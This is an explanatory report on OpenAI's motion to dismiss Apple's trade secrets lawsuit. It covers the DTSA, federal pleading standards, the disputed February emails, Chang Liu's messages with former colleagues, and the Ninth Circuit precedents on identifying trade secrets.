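# OpenAI's Request to Dismiss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit

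## Apple's lawsuit and what a motion to dismiss must show

*Apple Inc. v. Liu* is a lawsuit in the federal trial court in San Jose, California. Apple accuses OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees of taking Apple's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Apple sued on July 10, 2026, by filing a complaint, the document that states its allegations and legal claims. On August 5 the defendants filed a motion to dismiss, a request that Judge Edward Davila end the case early. They argue that the complaint would not support a legal claim even if its factual allegations were true.

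To rule on OpenAI's request, the judge has to decide whether the allegations in Apple's complaint are enough for the lawsuit to proceed. He does not have to determine what happened at either company.

### From partners to opponents

In June 2024, Apple and OpenAI announced plans to build ChatGPT into the iPhone, iPad and Mac, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came to Apple's headquarters for the announcement, according to the timeline in Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*, attributes the partnership to Apple's trouble bringing its own strong AI models to market. Relations cooled, most visibly in January 2026, when Apple chose Google's Gemini models to run Siri and other features. The partnership continues, and Apple says the lawsuit is separate from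 the ChatGPT agreement, which it is not challenging, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*.

The dispute is about hardware and starts with Tang Yew Tan, usually called Tang Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple, most recently as vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. Gurman (2026), in *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple*, reports that Tan told his bosses in late 2023 that he was leaving and that Apple, unusually, let him stay through February 2024 to manage the handover. By then, according to Gurman, he had begun work on a hardware venture with Altman and Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. The venture became io Products, which Tan and Ive founded with two other former Apple employees, Evans Hankey and Scott Cannon. OpenAI bought it in 2025, for $6.5 billion according to Gurman and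 $6.4 billion according to Axios. Tan is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple has not sued Ive.

Chang Liu, the first-named defendant, was a senior system electrical engineer at Apple for eight years. His last day there was January 22, 2026, according to *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), OpenAI's public reply to the lawsuit. He joined OpenAI the same month. Alyssa Peng, an Apple colleague he kept in touch with, followed him to OpenAI in April. Her messages with Liu are part of Apple's account, but she is not a defendant.

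Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI, and Gurman describes a recruiting drive that was still going in June 2026, when OpenAI hired the head of Apple's smart glasses work. Apple needs to show more than this hiring to win. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that hiring hundreds of Apple employees is not illegal in California, where state law lets workers leave for a competitor. He added that it would be a problem for OpenAI if the employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them (Stanford Law School, *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026).

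Only some details of what these people are building are public. MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026) reports that the first product is a portable smart speaker without a screen, with a rechargeable battery, a camera and parts that move on their own, and that a smartphone could follow as soon as 2027. OpenAI once hoped to ship its first device before the end of 2026. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026), it told a court in a separate trademark case, brought by the audio startup iyO, that nothing would reach customers before the end of February 2027. Apple had no OpenAI device to take apart and compare with its own when it sued, so its case had to rest on what people did with files, parts and conversations.

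### Who stands accused of what

Apple's 41-page complaint makes six claims, according to JURIST. Four are under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), the 2016 federal law that lets a company sue for misappropriation of its trade secrets. Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means or without permission. The other two claims, for breach of contract, are against only the two men and concern their intellectual property agreements with Apple. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) lists three corporate defendants: OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and io Products, LLC.

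| Defendant | Trade secret claim (DTSA) | Contract claim | What Apple alleges, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang Liu | Yes | Yes | He downloaded confidential files from Apple's network after he had left |
| Tang Tan | Yes | Yes | He used job interviews to draw out information about unreleased products |
| OpenAI (Foundation and Group PBC) | Yes | No | It obtained and exploited Apple's information through recruits, interviews and suppliers |
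| io Products | Yes | No | It took part in the same effort as OpenAI's hardware arm |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. Forlini noticed in the first days of the case that the allegations against Liu and Tan are detailed and come with messages from Apple-issued devices, while those against OpenAI as a whole are broader. Apple's explanation is that it can search only its own devices. It calls the known incidents "the tip of the iceberg" and expects the rest to come out in discovery, when each side must hand over documents and give testimony. Apple may be right, but a plaintiff ordinarily has to survive a motion to dismiss before reaching discovery, so Apple must oppose the motion with what it can already describe.

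Apple sued in California but left out the state's own trade secrets statute. James Gale, a trade secrets lawyer quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *Apple v OpenAI* (2026), saw this as strategic and suggested that Apple may want to avoid having to plead its secrets with "specificity and particularity" later on. The choice is risky because only the DTSA claims arise under federal law. The contract claims arise under state law and are in federal court because they accompany the DTSA claims. If the DTSA claims fail, the rest of the case may have to leave federal court too.

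Apple seeks damages, exemplary damages (an extra sum that the DTSA allows when the misappropriation was willful and malicious), attorneys' fees, and preliminary and permanent injunctions, according to *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A preliminary injunction is a court order that restrains a party while the lawsuit is pending. Apple also asks for the return of its information, the preservation of electronic evidence and a jury trial. The injunctions are probably a more serious threat to OpenAI than the monetary claims, since an order barring certain processes, suppliers or work by former Apple staff could force it to pause or redo parts of its hardware program.

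### What the Defend Trade Secrets Act requires

The DTSA puts few limits on the kind of information that can be a trade secret. Its definition, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 1839*, covers "all forms and types" of business, technical and engineering information, explicitly including designs, prototypes, methods and processes. A test procedure for a circuit board or a technique for finishing metal could qualify. The information must also relate to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce, and the iPhone is clearly such a product.

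Information must meet two conditions to qualify as a trade secret. Under the official text at govinfo (2021), the US government's publishing site, the owner must have "taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The information must also have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A dimension that anyone can measure on a phone from a shop fails the second condition, even if Apple guards the drawing closely. A valuable drawing may fail the first if Apple leaves it unsecured.

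A person can misappropriate a trade secret in more than one way. One is to acquire it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone got it by improper means. Another is to disclose or use it without the owner's consent in circumstances the statute specifies, such as after using improper means to get it. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1839*, "improper means" covers theft, bribery, lying, spying and the breach of a duty of secrecy. It does not cover reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) or discovering the same thing independently.

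Because improper acquisition suffices, Apple does not have to prove that any of its secrets went into an OpenAI device, as Lowenstein Sandler points out. OpenAI's lawyers open by claiming that the company "has no use, need or desire for Apple's trade secrets" and is building something entirely new, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *OpenAI seeks dismissal of Apple's trade secrets lawsuit*. If true, that would be a strong answer to a charge of use, but it would barely address a charge that an engineer copied files he had no right to open. Not everything an employee knows is a trade secret, however. Tan kept his knowledge of phone design when he changed jobs, and Lowenstein Sandler expects OpenAI to argue that some of what Apple claims as secret is the general expertise of the people who left.

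Apple must show that it had a trade secret, that the secret was misappropriated, and that the misappropriation caused or threatened harm. In their reply brief, quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI renews push to get Apple’s trade secret theft lawsuit tossed*, the defendants argue that Apple must also say what a particular secret is, why it qualifies for protection, and how a defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it, all "concerning the same information and the same Defendant". This statement of the law is partisan but useful, because a complaint can describe a secret well and allege a shocking act, yet still fail if nothing connects the two.

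### How a judge tests a complaint

The motion rests on Rule 12(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a defendant seek dismissal for "failure to state a claim". The judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor, and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy.

The judge assumes that Apple's allegations are true because there is no good way to test them yet. Nobody has testified or been cross-examined, and the documents that would settle the matter are often in the defendant's hands. A judge who chose between the two accounts now would be deciding the facts without the evidence, and in a case like Apple's would be taking that decision away from a jury. The assumption applies only to the motion, and if the case goes on, Apple has to prove what it alleged.

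For many years, federal courts let almost any complaint survive a motion to dismiss. The Supreme Court tightened the test in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a suit by telephone and internet customers who said that the regional phone companies had agreed not to compete. The facts in their complaint showed that each company had stayed out of the others' territory, but each might well have done so for its own reasons. The Court held that a plaintiff must allege enough facts to make a claim "plausible on its face", and it gave the expense of discovery as one reason for stopping weak cases early. *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) confirmed that this standard governs civil cases generally. Under *Iqbal*, the judge first sets aside statements that merely assert a legal conclusion, such as "the defendant misappropriated our trade secrets", because the judge has to accept only factual allegations as true.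 The judge then asks whether the remaining facts support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable. The facts must show more than a bare possibility of liability, but the plaintiff does not have to show that its version is probably right.

In an invented example, a bakery called Hartley's sues Nora, a baker who left it, and Millstone, the rival that hired her. Hartley's alleges that its "recipes, methods and supplier relationships" are trade secrets, that Millstone has hired nine of its bakers, that Millstone's bread has improved, and that Nora misappropriated the secrets. The judge disregards the last allegation because it is a legal conclusion. The rest describes only a broad category of information and some people who were free to change jobs, so the judge grants the motion to dismiss.

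Suppose instead that Hartley's complaint describes a four-page fermentation schedule for its rye loaf, developed over two years of trials. It says that three employees had the password, that all of them had signed confidentiality agreements, and that Nora logged in to Hartley's server and downloaded the schedule nine days after she started at Millstone. The claim against Nora goes forward because the complaint now identifies a secret, the measures that protected it, and an act. Nora may respond that her old manager had asked her to fetch the file, and she may eventually win on that ground, but the judge doesn't consider it at this stage because it is outside the complaint. The claim against Millstone could still fail unless Hartley's can add facts suggesting that Millstone received the schedule or that Nora took it in the course of her work there.

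A plaintiff can also weaken its case by including too much in its complaint. If Hartley's mentions that it never cancels former employees' passwords, the defendants can argue that its precautions were not reasonable, and they may use the admission because it appears in the complaint. OpenAI makes a similar argument about Liu's Apple login, which stayed active after he left. Gale argues in the Cozen O'Connor article that the reasonableness of a company's precautions is a factual question that judges do not typically resolve at this stage.

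Much of the dispute in the briefs is about how to apply these standards. Apple argues that the judge may not yet consider the text messages, website listing Apple codenames and copy of OpenAI's interview guide that the defendants submitted with their motion. The rule has exceptions, such as one for documents on which the complaint itself relies, so the objection does not automatically exclude every exhibit. The defendants also called their innocent explanation of Tan's conduct "at least equally plausible" as Apple's. Apple replied that a case goes forward when two plausible explanations compete, under the precedents of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the San Jose court. MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports both of Apple's arguments. Apple has the stronger position on the second, since the Ninth Circuit said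 much the same in *Starr v. Baca* (2011). But that rule helps Apple only if its own explanation is plausible, which the defendants deny. They argue that Rule 12 allows reasonable inferences but "does not permit speculation to substitute for the missing act of misappropriation". Much of the motion depends on questions such as whether Apple's allegation that Tan asked a candidate to bring parts to an interview supports a reasonable inference that he received confidential information, or only a guess.

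The dispute may continue even if the defendants win the motion. Judges often dismiss with leave to amend, which is permission to file a corrected complaint, and Gale predicted that Apple would likely get that chance even if OpenAI succeeded on some arguments. The defendants are asking for dismissal with prejudice, which would bar Apple from bringing the same claims again. If the judge denies the motion, it would mean only that Apple had alleged enough to continue.

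### The filings of July and August 2026

The papers on the dismissal request came in over less than seven weeks, with Apple's request for an injunction arriving in the middle.

- **July 10:** Apple files its complaint.
- **August 3:** Apple asks for a preliminary injunction to stop the defendants from using the disputed information during the case, a date that The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) takes from a later court filing by the parties.
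- **August 5:** The defendants file their motion to dismiss. It is 31 pages long, and Axios' *OpenAI moves to dismiss Apple's trade secret lawsuit* (2026) found variations of the word "fail" in it nearly 50 times.
- **August 19:** Apple files a 32-page opposition, arguing that OpenAI's defenses are disputes of fact for a later stage.
- **August 26:** The defendants file a 21-page reply, which completes the written argument ahead of a hearing set for October 1, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice* (2026).

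9to5Mac's *Apple hits back at OpenAI’s bid to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the motion's three main arguments. First, the defendants say that Apple "has failed to demonstrate it owns a protectable trade secret", because it describes general categories of product development rather than particular information. Second, they say that Apple has not alleged conduct that plausibly amounts to misappropriation by Liu, Tan or the companies. Third, they say that Apple "fails to plausibly allege any injury or ongoing harm".

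## OpenAI's public response to the lawsuit

OpenAI disputed the lawsuit in public almost four weeks before it did so in court. On July 10, the day Apple sued, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters, "We have no interest in other companies' trade secrets." A few days later, the company told Bloomberg that it took the allegations seriously but was "not aware of any evidence that this complaint has merit", and that it believed in letting people work wherever they choose. MacRumors' *OpenAI* (2026) read the last remark as a hint that OpenAI would present the case as Apple's reaction to losing staff.

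Neither statement denied that an employee had taken something, since an engineer can copy files that the company has no interest in. On August 3, hours after Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, OpenAI went further in a post titled "Apple is getting this wrong", saying "we do not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets". Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple’s Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) noted that OpenAI had gone from saying it didn't want Apple's secrets to saying it didn't have them.

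In the post, OpenAI called the lawsuit "careless, aggressive and oddly personal". It also published lawyers' emails from February and iMessages between Chang Liu and his former colleagues at Apple, so readers can check several of OpenAI's claims.

### The February emails

Apple wrote in its complaint that it contacted OpenAI in February, early in its investigation, to say that confidential information might be reaching OpenAI's business. It asked OpenAI to discuss its precautions, investigate and fix any problem. "OpenAI never responded," Apple wrote, in a passage quoted in 9to5Mac's *How an email mistake derailed talks between Apple and OpenAI*. OpenAI says Apple's outside lawyers "emailed the wrong person after confusing two Asian last names".

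OpenAI published five emails. Gabriel Gross, a partner at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, wrote on Apple's behalf. Che Chang is OpenAI's general counsel. Wang, who left Apple for OpenAI, is not a defendant.

| Sent (2026) | From and to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Mon., Feb. 23, 5:53 p.m. | Gross to Chang | Asks Chang to read an attached letter and say when he is free to discuss it. The subject line refers to former Apple employees at OpenAI keeping confidential information |
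| Mon., Feb. 23, 6:06 p.m. | Gross to Chang | Thanks him for "your phone call just now" and for offering to cooperate, and sends the letter again with three attachments |
| Mon., Feb. 23, 8:04 p.m. | Chang to two in-house lawyers at Apple | Complains that Gross "is lying about speaking with me on the phone", and asks whether Gross represents Apple and whether it has another lawyer he can deal with |
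| Tue., Feb. 24, 11:22 a.m. | Gross to Chang | Explains that he meant the thank-you email for Wang, who had called him, and apologizes |
| Wed., Feb. 25, 8:45 p.m. | An in-house Apple lawyer to Chang | Confirms that Weil represents Apple and refers further questions to the firm |

Gross's explanation covers only the thank-you email. OpenAI describes the whole contact as misdirected, but its own documents show that Apple's lawyer meant to send the opening email to OpenAI's chief lawyer. Gross addressed the 5:53 email to "Mr. Chang", and the next morning he referred to it as "my email and letter from yesterday" without suggesting that it had been misdirected. Siegler reads the exchange the same way in *OpenAI Shows Some Receipts*.

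Beneath the 5:53 email, OpenAI lists an attachment whose file name describes it as a letter from Gross to Wang. Gross may have sent Chang a copy of the letter to Wang to explain the matter, or the list may belong to the thank-you email, which included the attachments he forgot earlier. OpenAI did not publish the letter or the exhibits, so it is hard to know exactly what Apple told Chang.

OpenAI also wrote that Apple "now" admits the mix-up, and "only after we brought this to their attention". Gross did admit his error after Chang complained, and the complaint may be how he learned of it. But he admitted it in February, about fifteen hours after the complaint. He withdrew the claim about the phone call in the same email, so Apple's August concession that the call never happened was not new either.

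The post is least fair in its use of the phrase "resolving any issues", which OpenAI presents as Apple's description of where things stood. In Gross's email, the phrase refers to Wang, who had "offered to cooperate with Apple in resolving any issues". Pusateri told NBC News that Chang did not reply because he took the email to mean that the matter was resolved. Daring Fireball's *Lawyer for Apple Mixed Up Two OpenAI Employees’ Names* (2026) found that explanation senseless, and it is a generous reading of an email about one employee's cooperation. Still, Gross did not repeat his request for a conversation, and Apple's in-house lawyer only invited questions. Siegler calls OpenAI's retelling "fairly disingenuous", but also faults Apple for treating the breakdown as a failure to respond when its own lawyer helped cause it.

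OpenAI's account of what came next is better supported. It says it heard nothing more until Apple sued four and a half months later (which it rounds up to five), and Apple describes no further attempt to contact it. OpenAI is probably also right that Apple did not raise the lawsuit's specific allegations in February. Apple says it discovered the main facts by continuing to investigate, and some of the downloads it attributes to Liu had not yet happened.

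The Washington Examiner's *Apple admits to accidentally emailing wrong person at OpenAI* (2026) quotes Apple's account from its injunction request. According to Apple, its outside lawyer, Gross, sent one email to Chang by mistake and another to clear up the error, and OpenAI answered none of his three emails. Chang asked Apple's in-house lawyers whether Gross represented the company, but after they confirmed that he did, OpenAI "again never responded". This account matches the published emails and includes Chang's message to Apple, which the complaint left out. "Never responded" is accurate only in the sense that OpenAI did not address the substance of Apple's concerns.

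The episode is embarrassing for both companies but has almost no bearing on the motion to dismiss. The DTSA does not require a company to warn a rival before suing. Stanford professor Mark Lemley said that such questions "don't provide a basis for dismissing the case" and that letters between the lawyers would not be admissible, according to Inc.'s *Apple Made 1 Small Mistake in Its Massive Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

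### What Liu's messages contain

OpenAI also wrote that Apple "only now admits" that its employees had asked Liu for help after he left. The iMessages, dated January 22 to March 5, show that they did ask him. Most are between Liu and one colleague, whom OpenAI calls Apple Employee #1.

They begin with a messy handover, in which the colleague spent parts of two days copying Liu's files, first to a small drive and then by AirDrop, Apple's wireless transfer feature. Liu suggested also taking everything else in his Apple iCloud folder. On January 23, the day after Liu's last day, the colleague planned to finish copying and then press "the sad button in workday", apparently the step in Apple's personnel software that would complete his departure. The colleague pressed it early, nervous after an alert that someone named Chang had joined a spreadsheet. Liu replied that it was probably "the new Chang".

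OpenAI listed the messages in Coordinated Universal Time, so some were sent in California on the evening before the date shown. On the evening of Monday, January 26, the colleague still had a laptop signed in to Liu's iCloud account, and Liu was due to start at OpenAI the next morning. Liu was happy for the colleague to keep using the account for files but suggested signing out of iMessage, since "my new company stuff" might appear there. That night the colleague also asked what Apple had decided about shipping something whose name OpenAI blacked out, and Liu replied with schedule details. The colleague signed out of the account at the end of the week and told Liu that no copy of his files remained on the laptop.

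The questions continued after Liu started at OpenAI. On February 13 the colleague asked for a "brief refresh" on a technical matter and the name of an engineer who understood it. The conversation includes an Apple schematic, which the colleague seems to have sent. Liu remarked that the people who would know were "in my court now", presumably because they had also gone to OpenAI.

On March 5 Liu joined a group conversation about how one component supplied power to another. He directed the group to a diagram in "our team box folder" and named people to contact. Two minutes later someone wrote, "this is highly irregular, please remove me from this thread". The Decoder's *OpenAI fires back at Apple's trade secret lawsuit with chat logs* attributes the message to Liu, while Siegler attributes it to one of the Apple employees. Siegler is more likely to be right, because Liu had just given a long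 and helpful answer, and the person who asked the question then thanked him and told the others to continue internally.

OpenAI removed the other participants' names and the Apple information from the messages, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive the conversations were. The removed information seems to include product names, parts and dates. OpenAI describes it as "Apple confidential information", so by its own account its employee Liu was discussing such information with Apple employees weeks after he had changed jobs. Most of it went from Liu to Apple, which already owned it. That supports OpenAI's account that he was helping former colleagues, and Siegler thought the messages looked more like bad judgment on both sides than a coordinated effort to steal.

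Apple does not dispute that Liu helped. In its injunction request, quoted by Daring Fireball, Apple says it is suing over Liu's alleged downloads from a different storage service between February and April, not over those conversations or the iCloud files. Whether the messages help explain those downloads is a question for the claims against Liu. OpenAI blames Liu's continued access on Apple's failure to close departing employees' accounts, while Apple alleges a "rare, previously unknown authentication bug", as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes. The published documents do not establish why Liu still had access.

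### Claims that OpenAI did not document

OpenAI defended Tang Tan by writing that he "has always been clear with the team" that OpenAI must not use other companies' confidential information. It published nothing to support this defense, such as an email or a written policy to that effect.

OpenAI's statement that it had "offered to work with Apple to resolve this" has some support in Apple's filing. After suing, Apple offered to hold off on requesting an injunction if OpenAI accepted five conditions. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*, OpenAI agreed to three of them: not to access or use Apple's confidential information, to stop any ongoing use or disclosure, and to preserve evidence. The companies could not agree on forensic inspections of devices and accounts, or on a search of OpenAI's systems for Apple's information.

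Patrick Curran, a lawyer for OpenAI at Quinn Emanuel, objected in a July 20 email, which Apple later filed with the court, that Apple had proposed questionnaires for hundreds of OpenAI employees without saying which secrets to look for. The objection is reasonable, since nobody can search efficiently for "Apple confidential information" in general. But an inspection and a search were the two steps that could have tested OpenAI's claim that it has none of Apple's secrets.

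That claim was hard to be sure of on August 3. Apple said in its injunction request that several former employees now at OpenAI had contacted it after the lawsuit about returning Apple devices they had kept, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Asks Judge to Dismiss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit*. Those devices could hold secret files even if no one at OpenAI wanted them. Apple also said it had identified 11 more former employees as possible witnesses or participants, and alleged that one of them took screenshots of confidential documents before a job interview. OpenAI dismissed these as "vague accusations about other former employees", which is a fair description of the overall number but less fair of the screenshot allegation.

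### The language of the motion

The defendants filed their motion to dismiss two days after the post, and parts of it use similar language. In the post, OpenAI had credited Apple with a reputation for "obsessing over the smallest details". Its lawyers wrote in the motion that Apple had built its name on such attention and that "This lawsuit does the opposite", a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit*. They also called the complaint "rotten to its core", a phrase taken from the complaint itself, in which Apple had described OpenAI's hardware business as "rotten to its core by its illegal reliance on misappropriated trade secrets" (Fortune, 2026).

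The lawyers also called the lawsuit "baseless and pretextual" and argued that Apple was trying to compensate for losing employees and for "its failures to integrate AI into its products", KSL reported. The accusation has some basis, since Apple has lost employees to OpenAI and chose Google's models for Siri. But Apple's motives do not affect whether its complaint states a legal claim. They could matter at the end of the case, because the DTSA lets a judge award attorneys' fees to a defendant who defeats a claim brought in bad faith.

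OpenAI's claim that it has "no use, need or desire for Apple's trade secrets" is closer to the July statement than to the post. OpenAI denies a motive but does not say whether it has the secrets. The claim cannot win the motion because it raises a question of fact that would be resolved later in the lawsuit.

Other passages bear on the legal test because they concern what Apple left out of its complaint, which the judge can check by reading it. The lawyers point out that Apple "does not allege that Mr. Liu ever disclosed a file to OpenAI", according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI asks for Apple’s trade secrets lawsuit to be dismissed*. They also argue that Apple's "generalized product development categories" do not describe trade secrets, as KSL reported. This second argument leads the motion but is missing from the August 3 post. Curran had made it privately in his July email, writing that the complaint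 "fails to even remotely identify any trade secrets". Daring Fireball called his email "a far better response" than the post.

Parts of the motion serve as both public defense and legal argument. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that former employees were often "trying to help Apple, at Apple's request", in a passage quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple’s Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). This defends the employees' character and supports the argument that Apple's inference of theft is implausible, though that argument relies partly on messages that Apple says the judge may not consider yet. The lawyers also accused Apple of treating "the foreseeable consequences of its own systems and policies" as evidence of theft by people who were "not aware of their latent access", according to Axios. That accusation blames Apple, but it also bears on whether Apple took reasonable measures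 to protect its information and whether Liu knew that he had no right to open the files.

OpenAI's tone sharpened again on August 31, when it opposed the injunction. According to Axios, it called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making" and a "witch hunt", and wrote that Apple could not use "its own sloppy procedures" to blame others.

### Apple's replies and the reaction to the post

Apple said much less in public. When it sued, it said in a statement that "significant evidence has emerged suggesting individuals employed by OpenAI" had taken confidential information about unreleased technologies, processes and products. When OpenAI filed its motion, Apple referred reporters to the same statement, according to Claims Journal. The statement is more cautious than the complaint, in which Apple wrote that OpenAI itself "has been stealing" Apple's secrets "at every level". The statement accuses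 individuals, and the evidence Apple has described is also strongest against individuals.

Apple used sharper language in court. In its August 19 opposition, it said the motion "relies on distortion, speculation, and improper extrinsic evidence", meaning material from outside the complaint. In response to OpenAI's account of Liu, it wrote, "A manager's transition question is not authorization to raid Apple's confidential repository." In *Apple fires back at OpenAI’s bid to dismiss its trade secret lawsuit*, KNTS considered this the sharpest line in the filing. 9to5Mac reported that Apple also argued the defendants were offering innocent explanations for conduct it had never alleged, citing the requests from Liu's former colleagues as an example.

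Commentators mostly doubted that the post had helped OpenAI's legal position. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI fires back at Apple, publishing private emails to counter trade-secret claims*, described it as an attempt to point out flaws in Apple's case and perhaps to win over the public. Tech Brew's *Is OpenAI getting this wrong?* noted that the messages do not directly rebut the central allegation of a coordinated effort, and that OpenAI had published Elon Musk's emails in 2024 in response to his lawsuit over its nonprofit mission. Musk withdrew that suit but filed a similar one months later. Siegler noted that publishing the emails did not prevent a trial, although OpenAI won it.

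Siegler also thought the messages might help OpenAI more later in the case. Many jurors will have had a former colleague ask for help with an old project, and they may be more willing than a lawyer to see Liu's answers as a human mistake.

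## Whether Apple identified trade secrets and protected them

Before addressing what Liu or Tan did with Apple's information, OpenAI's motion to dismiss argues that Apple has not said what its trade secrets are, and that Apple's security was too loose for the information to qualify. Either argument could defeat all four DTSA claims if it held for everything Apple says it lost, because misappropriation requires a trade secret.

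### The argument through three briefs

In the August 5 motion, quoted by KSL, OpenAI's lawyers objected to Apple's "generalized product development categories". According to iClarified, these include component architecture, confidential testing data, proprietary manufacturing processes and supplier relationships. Every phone maker has these, so a judge could not tell from the categories alone what Apple knows that Samsung doesn't.

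According to 9to5Mac, Apple answered on August 19 that its complaint "sufficiently identifies specific trade secrets that defendants misappropriated", and it cited cases where courts had accepted similar detail. Its best example is a presentation on how to manufacture and test main logic boards, the circuit boards that carry a device's processor and other main chips. Apple alleges that Liu downloaded the presentation after he left.

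Apple also argued that it did not yet have to give more detail about its secrets, citing *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision. According to MacRumors, Apple reads the decision to mean that a disagreement over how well a plaintiff has identified its secrets is a "fact dispute" for trial or summary judgment (a ruling on the evidence without a trial).

In their August 26 reply, the defendants still called Apple's secrets "vague categories and catch-alls", but they now mainly argued that Apple had never connected a particular secret to the reason it qualifies for protection and to a defendant's improper act.

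The defendants worded this test themselves. The first two links divide up the usual requirement that the plaintiff had a trade secret, and the third is the requirement of misappropriation. The defendants add that all three links must concern the same information and the same defendant, which seems right. Otherwise, Apple could use one document to show that it has secrets and an unrelated incident to show that someone behaved badly.

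### How much detail the law requires

The Ninth Circuit's main decision on identifying trade secrets is *InteliClear, LLC v. ETC Global Holdings*, a 2020 opinion by Judge Ronald Gould. InteliClear had built a database for clearing and settling stock trades, and ETC used it under license. ETC ended the license in 2018 and launched its own system. InteliClear's designer noticed that one of ETC's tables had the same unusual column names as InteliClear's, and a forensics firm that compared the systems reported "abundant evidence" of identical elements.

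InteliClear's broadest description of its secrets covered the system's "unique design and concepts" and its software, formulas, processes, tables and logic, which is more or less the whole product. ETC asked for summary judgment one day after discovery opened. InteliClear responded with a sealed statement in which the system's designer listed particular tables, columns, account identifiers and methods. The trial judge still ruled for ETC, partly because the designer had named only "some" of the secrets and InteliClear might claim others later, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling.

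Gould wrote that a plaintiff must describe a secret with "sufficient particularity" to separate it from general knowledge in the trade and from the special knowledge of people skilled in it. Catchall phrases, broad categories, and references to hundreds of documents that supposedly contain the secrets are not enough. Defendants need to know what claims they are answering, and a judge or jury usually lacks the expertise to pick out the secret parts of a complex system. But Gould held that one sufficiently identified secret was enough for InteliClear's claim to proceed, and that it made "good sense" to refine the list through discovery.

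OpenAI's complaint about "catch-alls" echoes this opinion. But the opinion is weaker support for OpenAI because InteliClear had to meet the test for summary judgment, when a plaintiff must produce evidence. The same trial judge had earlier refused to dismiss InteliClear's trade secret claims at the stage Apple's case has reached.

*Quintara* arose between those two stages, during discovery. Quintara, a DNA-sequencing company in California, sued a competitor over customer and vendor databases, marketing plans, software and other information, according to the law firm Proskauer. Judge William Alsup, of the same federal district court hearing Apple's case, struck nine of Quintara's 11 alleged secrets. He found that Quintara had not identified them with "reasonable particularity", according to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Says District Court Abused Its Discretion* (2025).

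That phrase comes from section 2019.210 of California's Code of Civil Procedure. A company that sues under the state's trade secrets statute must identify its secrets in that much detail before it can begin discovery about them. It normally gives the defendant the list in confidence, separately from the public complaint. The rule prevents a company from searching a rival's files and then claiming what it finds there as its own secrets.

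According to Foley & Lardner's *Federal Trade Secret Plaintiffs Are Not Required to Identify Their Trade Secrets*, many federal judges in California had also applied this rule, or something close to it, to DTSA claims. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Watch* (2020) read *InteliClear* as confirming that federal law contained a similar requirement, but noted that the judges had not tied it to any specific words in the DTSA. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reading in *Quintara*, holding that the DTSA has no such rule and that whether a plaintiff has described its trade secrets with enough particularity is ordinarily a question for summary judgment or trial.

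| Stage | Claim under California's statute | DTSA claim after *Quintara* |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint in federal court | Enough facts to make a trade secret plausible | The same |
| Before discovery | A list of secrets with "reasonable particularity" | No automatic duty to provide a list, though a judge can manage when and how the plaintiff discloses its secrets |
| Summary judgment or trial | A secret clear enough to separate from general knowledge in the trade | The same |

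The difference in the middle row probably explains why Apple did not sue under the California statute. After *Quintara*, Cooley's *Impact of Ninth Circuit’s Recent Decision in Federal Trade Secret Cases* (2025) suggested that fewer plaintiffs might now add a state claim to a federal one. The difference mattered on October 13, when Judge Davila ordered OpenAI to produce some documents on a faster schedule, as Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reported. If Apple had also brought a state claim, the defendants could have argued that it had to give them a list of its trade secrets first. They can still ask for one, since the Ninth Circuit left judges the power to manage disclosure, which Skadden's *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures* (2025) suggested could help defendants.

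*Quintara* is less useful to Apple on the motion to dismiss than Apple suggests. The Ninth Circuit wrote that a DTSA claim in such a situation "will rarely be dismissible as a discovery sanction", meaning a penalty for failing to meet an obligation during discovery. OpenAI's motion is based on the contents of the complaint, where Apple must still plausibly allege, among other things, that it had a trade secret.

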